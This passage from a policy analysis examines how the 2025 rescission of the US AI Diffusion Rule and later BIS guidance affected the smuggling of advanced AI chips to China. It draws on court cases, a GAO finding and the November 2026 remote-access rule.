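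BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of power for advanced chips, enough for about 1,000 H100 servers. It is concerned that a large site could train AI models for companies in countries of concern. The threshold is too high to help much against smuggling, because the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have needed only about 3 megawatts.

### Training AI for Chinese companies

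The second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), concerns remote access. It lists three activities that may need a licence: supplying chips to a cloud provider that will train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, transferring chips already abroad for the same purpose, and, for Americans, supporting such training in any way.

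The requirement applies only if the person also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Malaysian data centre that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not have needed a licence on this ground. The press release refers to "training and inference" (inference means running a finished model), but the policy statement covers only training.

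In the same document, BIS also warns that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests, for example by training models that could support Chinese military intelligence, even if the company has broken no US rule. Listing cuts a company off from many US goods unless BIS grants a licence. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings outside ordinary US jurisdiction. A data-centre owner that depends on Nvidia may therefore turn away a risky Chinese customer whom it could lawfully serve.

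### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's Ascend chips

The third document applies an older rule, General Prohibition 10, to Chinese chips. The rule forbids people from buying, selling, using, storing, financing or servicing an item under US jurisdiction if they know that someone has violated, or is about to violate, export controls in connection with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and covers any other Chinese-designed chip powerful enough to meet the control thresholds. BIS reasons in three steps:

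1. Chinese companies probably designed these chips with American software, or had them manufactured on equipment derived from American technology. Either would bring the chips under US jurisdiction.
2. The designer then probably needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could also require a licence.
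3. Unless BIS granted those licences, there is a high probability that someone broke the rules in making the chip.

Since "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, publishing this reasoning puts every potential user on notice. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the guidance "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Users can rebut the presumption by confirming with their supplier that the licences exist. Otherwise they risk fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart.

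Lichtenbaum (2025), a former senior export control official, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS had used the same method after Russia invaded Ukraine. The agency published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US controls, so any company that serviced one could no longer claim not to know. For chips, BIS officials told companies that even supplying another part for a server containing an Ascend chip could break the rule. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for that unclear, because the supplier does not use or service the chip itself.

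The first version of the press release went further than the guidance and said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days, BIS replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded the update on 16 May. The new wording fits the legal position better, since a user can rebut a presumption by showing that the chip was lawful.

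China's Ministry of Commerce said the guidance was still discriminatory, and on 21 May it warned that anyone who helped carry it out could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational company could now face penalties in the US for using Ascend chips and in China for refusing them on American instructions.

The Ascend guidance does little against smuggling, because it aims to discourage the use of Chinese chips, not to keep American ones out of China. The two aims can conflict, since a Chinese developer that gave up Ascend chips would need more Nvidia chips, whether licensed or smuggled. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government itself approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a House committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

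### Leaving the checks to sellers

Red flags help prevent diversion only if sellers look for them, and a seller loses money by turning a customer away. The Diffusion Rule would have sent large Tier 2 orders to officials with no stake in the sale. Under the May 2025 guidance, the manufacturer in the invented example decides for itself whether Meranti's answers are good enough.

Defenders of the guidance can reply that the penalties give sellers a reason to be careful. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $240 million for the $120 million Malaysian order. If a server maker earned 10 percent on that order, a 5 percent chance of the full fine would wipe out its expected profit. For a company that earned 70 percent, closer to Nvidia's margins, the chance would have to be 35 percent. Losing the right to export would hurt either company far more.

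But those chances may be low. On Epoch AI's assumptions, most diversions never come to light. When one does, investigators must show that the seller, and not just the broker, had "knowledge". The guidance makes that easier to prove against a seller that ignored obvious warnings. But a seller that collected every certificate, visited the hall once and saw the servers in place would have a good defence, even if the chips went to China a few weeks later.

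## Did rescission weaken defences against smuggling?

Rescission weakened the defences on paper. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian-owned company ordering thousands of H100s would have needed a licence and faced a cap, and after May 2025 neither applied. Compared with the law of December 2024, however, the defences should have been slightly stronger, because BIS said it was returning to the old requirements and added its list of red flags. The hardest comparison is with the Diffusion Rule as BIS could have enforced it with the staff it had, because BIS never enforced the rule and there is therefore no before-and-after test. Smuggling totals cannot isolate the effect of rescission either, because Nvidia's products and US policy on sales to China also changed after May 2025.

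The return to the old law was also less complete than it first appeared.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, from the regulation on end users into the new worldwide licence requirement. That requirement covered the subsidiaries too, so the move left no gap. But in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, including this requirement, and it did not restore the old text of the headquarters test, which no longer mentioned these chips.

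The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS reasoned that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule had never covered it. A spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that the requirement had "been in place since 2023". The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the May 2025 announcement as a return to the 2023 test.

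Others in Washington thought there had been a real gap. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that administration officials worried that companies such as Alibaba had legally bought Blackwells, the generation after the H100, through subsidiaries outside China. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, praised the administration for closing "this loophole". *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described "industry-wide confusion" and suggested that some exporters might need to disclose past sales to BIS.

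BIS's account of what it meant in 2025 is plausible. But an exporter could have read the announcement differently in good faith, which would make it hard to punish exporters for sales made that year.

Nobody has published a count of those sales. One unnamed chip industry source told Reuters that they totalled hundreds of thousands of chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had bought them "very likely at scale". Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring licences. That letter may not have bound the server makers and resellers from whom many customers buy.

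If the source was right, the number of chips that went through this gap in a year may have exceeded Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Unlike smugglers, a subsidiary could order in its own name and keep the servers in Malaysia, without false papers or unmarked boxes. Under BIS's interpretation, these sales were still diversion because they lacked a licence.

The guidance also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Baker McKenzie points out that BIS did not define the term. According to the congressional news service Legis1, the Republican Bill Huizenga pressed the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, at a House hearing in July on why Chinese companies could apparently keep their Blackwell chips.

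The Diffusion Rule would have clearly covered these subsidiaries. But BIS could have rescinded it without leaving their coverage unclear, by restoring the old wording in May 2025 or publishing its one-page clarification then.

### Chips ordered straight from the factory

In January 2025 BIS addressed a related gap at chip factories with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It issued the rule after Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The rule required factories to presume that an advanced chip was subject to the strictest controls unless the customer passed certain checks.

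That presumption matters only if the chip needs a licence for its destination. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its force when it stopped enforcing the worldwide licence. A factory could again make chips for an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia without a BIS licence. Kessler had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would still break US rules. That protection is weaker than the worldwide licence, because a factory deceived by the front company has no reason to apply for a licence. Warren noted that neither the May guidance nor a set of answers BIS published in June dealt with the problem.

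### Was the rule still law?

Warren had also asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can overturn them through a fast procedure. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress. The Commerce Department argued that its press release only told the public how it intended to use its discretion while it prepared a formal rescission.

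The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, rejected that argument. It found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final, applied to everyone and suspended licensing and reporting duties that companies would otherwise have had, so BIS should have submitted the order to Congress. In the meantime, the rule "remains legally in effect".

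On this view, the law covered Chinese subsidiaries throughout, and the only gap was in enforcement. The finding meant that a company that sold 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a licence might have broken a rule even though it had followed BIS's public instructions. The law firm Pillsbury warned of a five-year limitation period, although it thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. This did little to stop smuggling, because BIS did not resume enforcement.

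### The smuggling cases

Court records contain little evidence so far about smuggling since rescission, because cases take years to surface. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026, but the alleged conduct dates from 2023 and 2024. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), prosecutors say the company bought restricted servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the end users, and had them re-exported to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid it more than $176 million in ten months.

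Rescission cannot have caused any of this, and the Diffusion Rule might not have stopped it. One alleged order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight H100s, the order was for 216 chips, just above the level at which the small-order exception required advance notice to BIS. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, or five times a company's annual allowance under the exception. Three front companies with separate owners could have bought that many in two years without applying for a licence, though their certificates might have helped investigators later.

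The August 2025 charges in Los Angeles also mostly concern the period before rescission. Federal prosecutors accused two people of using another Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send H100s and other chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. Only the last two months of that period came after rescission was announced in May. The Diffusion Rule would have required the buyers to sign certificates, and a freight forwarder claiming to be the end user of AI chips should have looked suspicious. But small shipments could still have gone ahead under the small-order exception.

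The case that best supports the Diffusion Rule is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Super Micro allegedly sent servers, many of them assembled in the US, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia that had ordered them. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

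At the 2024 Malaysian order's price of $50,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 H100s, roughly the rule's three-year allocation for an entire country. That is far too many for the small-order exception, so the company would have had to apply for licences or approved status, and officials could have asked to inspect its data centre. Officials might still have approved the application, since the alleged organisers included people inside the manufacturer who could have helped with the paperwork. Even so, a rule that let officials review every large order was most likely to work in a case like this.

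The timing of the shipments also suggests that the organisers were rushing to beat the Diffusion Rule, presumably because they expected it to make their business harder. About $510 million of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin. Gerut (2026), in Fortune, reports messages urging shipment "before May 13". She connects the deadline with President Trump, but the date fits the Diffusion Rule better. This is still a guess about motive. Most of the dated conduct also came before the rescission, so it cannot show that rescission increased smuggling.

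The one widely repeated estimate for 2025 comes from the Financial Times, which reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of that year. AIScroll's *Supermicro Co-Founder Indicted for Smuggling $2.5B in AI Chips to China* repeats the figure. Those three months followed the Trump administration's April restrictions on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. At $50,000 per chip, $1 billion is about 20,000 chips, while Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is 35,000 per quarter. Smuggling may well have grown, since the newspaper's figure is a minimum and Grunewald and Fist's is a modelled total, but the $1 billion figure does not show that it did.

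A case in Taiwan seems to be the clearest example from after the rescission. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports charges involving a chip that Nvidia only began shipping in the second half of 2025. But the Diffusion Rule placed Taiwan in Tier 1, so for Taiwanese-owned buyers it would have relied mainly on Taiwan's own authorities, who brought these charges.

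### Too few investigators

BIS could not have fully enforced the Diffusion Rule with the staff it has now. Kessler (2026) told Congress on 14 July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 of them abroad, to cover every kind of controlled product. He asked for 669, including 65 abroad, and for the enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million.

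Kessler also pointed to a sharp rise in fines, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest recent settlements he listed involved chipmaking equipment and design software, so they are little evidence of how often BIS catches Malaysian shell companies.

BIS's shortage of staff weakens the case for both the Diffusion Rule and the guidance that replaced it. The rule's small-order certificates would have been of little use if nobody checked them, and the guidance's red flags are of little use if sellers expect no investigation. The country caps did not depend on detecting fraud, though, and licence applications would still have given BIS the names of large buyers. Even with BIS poorly staffed, the rule would therefore probably have made an operation on the scale of the Super Micro case harder to run, but it would have made little difference to smuggling in small lots.

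Other decisions affected the defences at the same time. According to Legis1, by July 2026 the administration had gone eight months without adding a company to the Entity List, during a trade truce with China. That made one of the red flags, a customer sharing an address with a listed company, less useful against new front companies.

In January 2026 the US also relaxed its controls on China itself. Under the new policy, BIS considers sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). By July BIS had approved about $10 billion of H200 licences. Kessler confirmed that month that Chinese companies had bought some of the chips, but called the number of shipments very small. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even a few would help China's military. The policy could reduce H200 smuggling,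 because a Chinese company that can buy the chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them. But it did not extend to Blackwells, so smugglers could concentrate on those. A fall in H200 smuggling in 2026 would therefore not prove that the red flags worked.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The same document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other penalties.

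By then, US policymakers were scrutinising Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the new licences for the five countries, provided the seller reports the transaction. This exempts American cloud companies building data centres in Malaysia. Smugglers could also use the exemption, since Earthmade and ALX Solutions were both American companies. A smuggler could set up an American company, name it as the end user in Malaysia and order chips without a licence. Reselling them to a Malaysian firm would require a licence, but a smuggler would not apply for one. How easily smugglers can abuse the exemption will depend on what sellers must report and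 whether BIS checks it.

Most of the rule concerns remote access. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that since 2009 BIS had treated cloud computing as outside export controls. Sellers now need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of them. Owners who already rent out that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

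Renting chips abroad is separate from smuggling them, but a Chinese developer that can no longer rent Blackwells in Johor has more reason to have them smuggled to Shenzhen.

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia | Licence or approved status, except for small orders | Licence |
| American-owned data centre in Malaysia | Licence or approved status, except for small orders | No licence, but the seller reports |
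| Indian-owned buyer in India | Licence or approved status, except for small orders | No licence |
| Japanese-owned buyer in Japan | No licence; buyer signs a certificate | No licence |
| Cap on each country | Yes, for most countries | No |
| Renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | No general licence requirement | Licence above 12 million TPP |

The table assumes that the chips stay with the buyer and that none of the computing power goes to Chinese customers, except in the last row.

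BIS repealed the worldwide licence requirement, several exceptions and the controls on AI model weights. It kept its worldwide jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology, and an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. It also tightened the foundry rule. The new licence requirements close part of the gap that Warren described, since a factory now needs a licence to send presumed AI chips to an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia. Shipments to an unvetted company in India would still be covered only if the company had a Chinese headquarters or parent.

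Supporters of the Diffusion Rule can call this a partial return to its method. For eighteen months the administration relied on sellers to check their own customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then decided that officials should see the orders. Those two countries appear in both Los Angeles cases, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds Southeast Asian transit points in a wider set of prosecutions. On this reading, rescission left the main known route open eighteen months longer than necessary.

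Defenders of the rescission can answer that BIS now reviews orders from the five countries where the evidence of diversion is strongest, and that this is enough. This approach avoids rationing chips to Poland or making an Indian cloud company wait for approval, and it gives BIS more time for each application. In Malaysia, the new rule may even be stricter for small buyers than the old one, if BIS has left no exception for them.

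The supporters' interpretation fits the sequence of events better, because BIS did change its mind about those countries. The rule took effect in late November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether covering five countries is enough. Much depends on how fast BIS reacts when smugglers move. Asia Times recalls reports from July 2025 that the administration was planning chip controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and those controls came sixteen months later.
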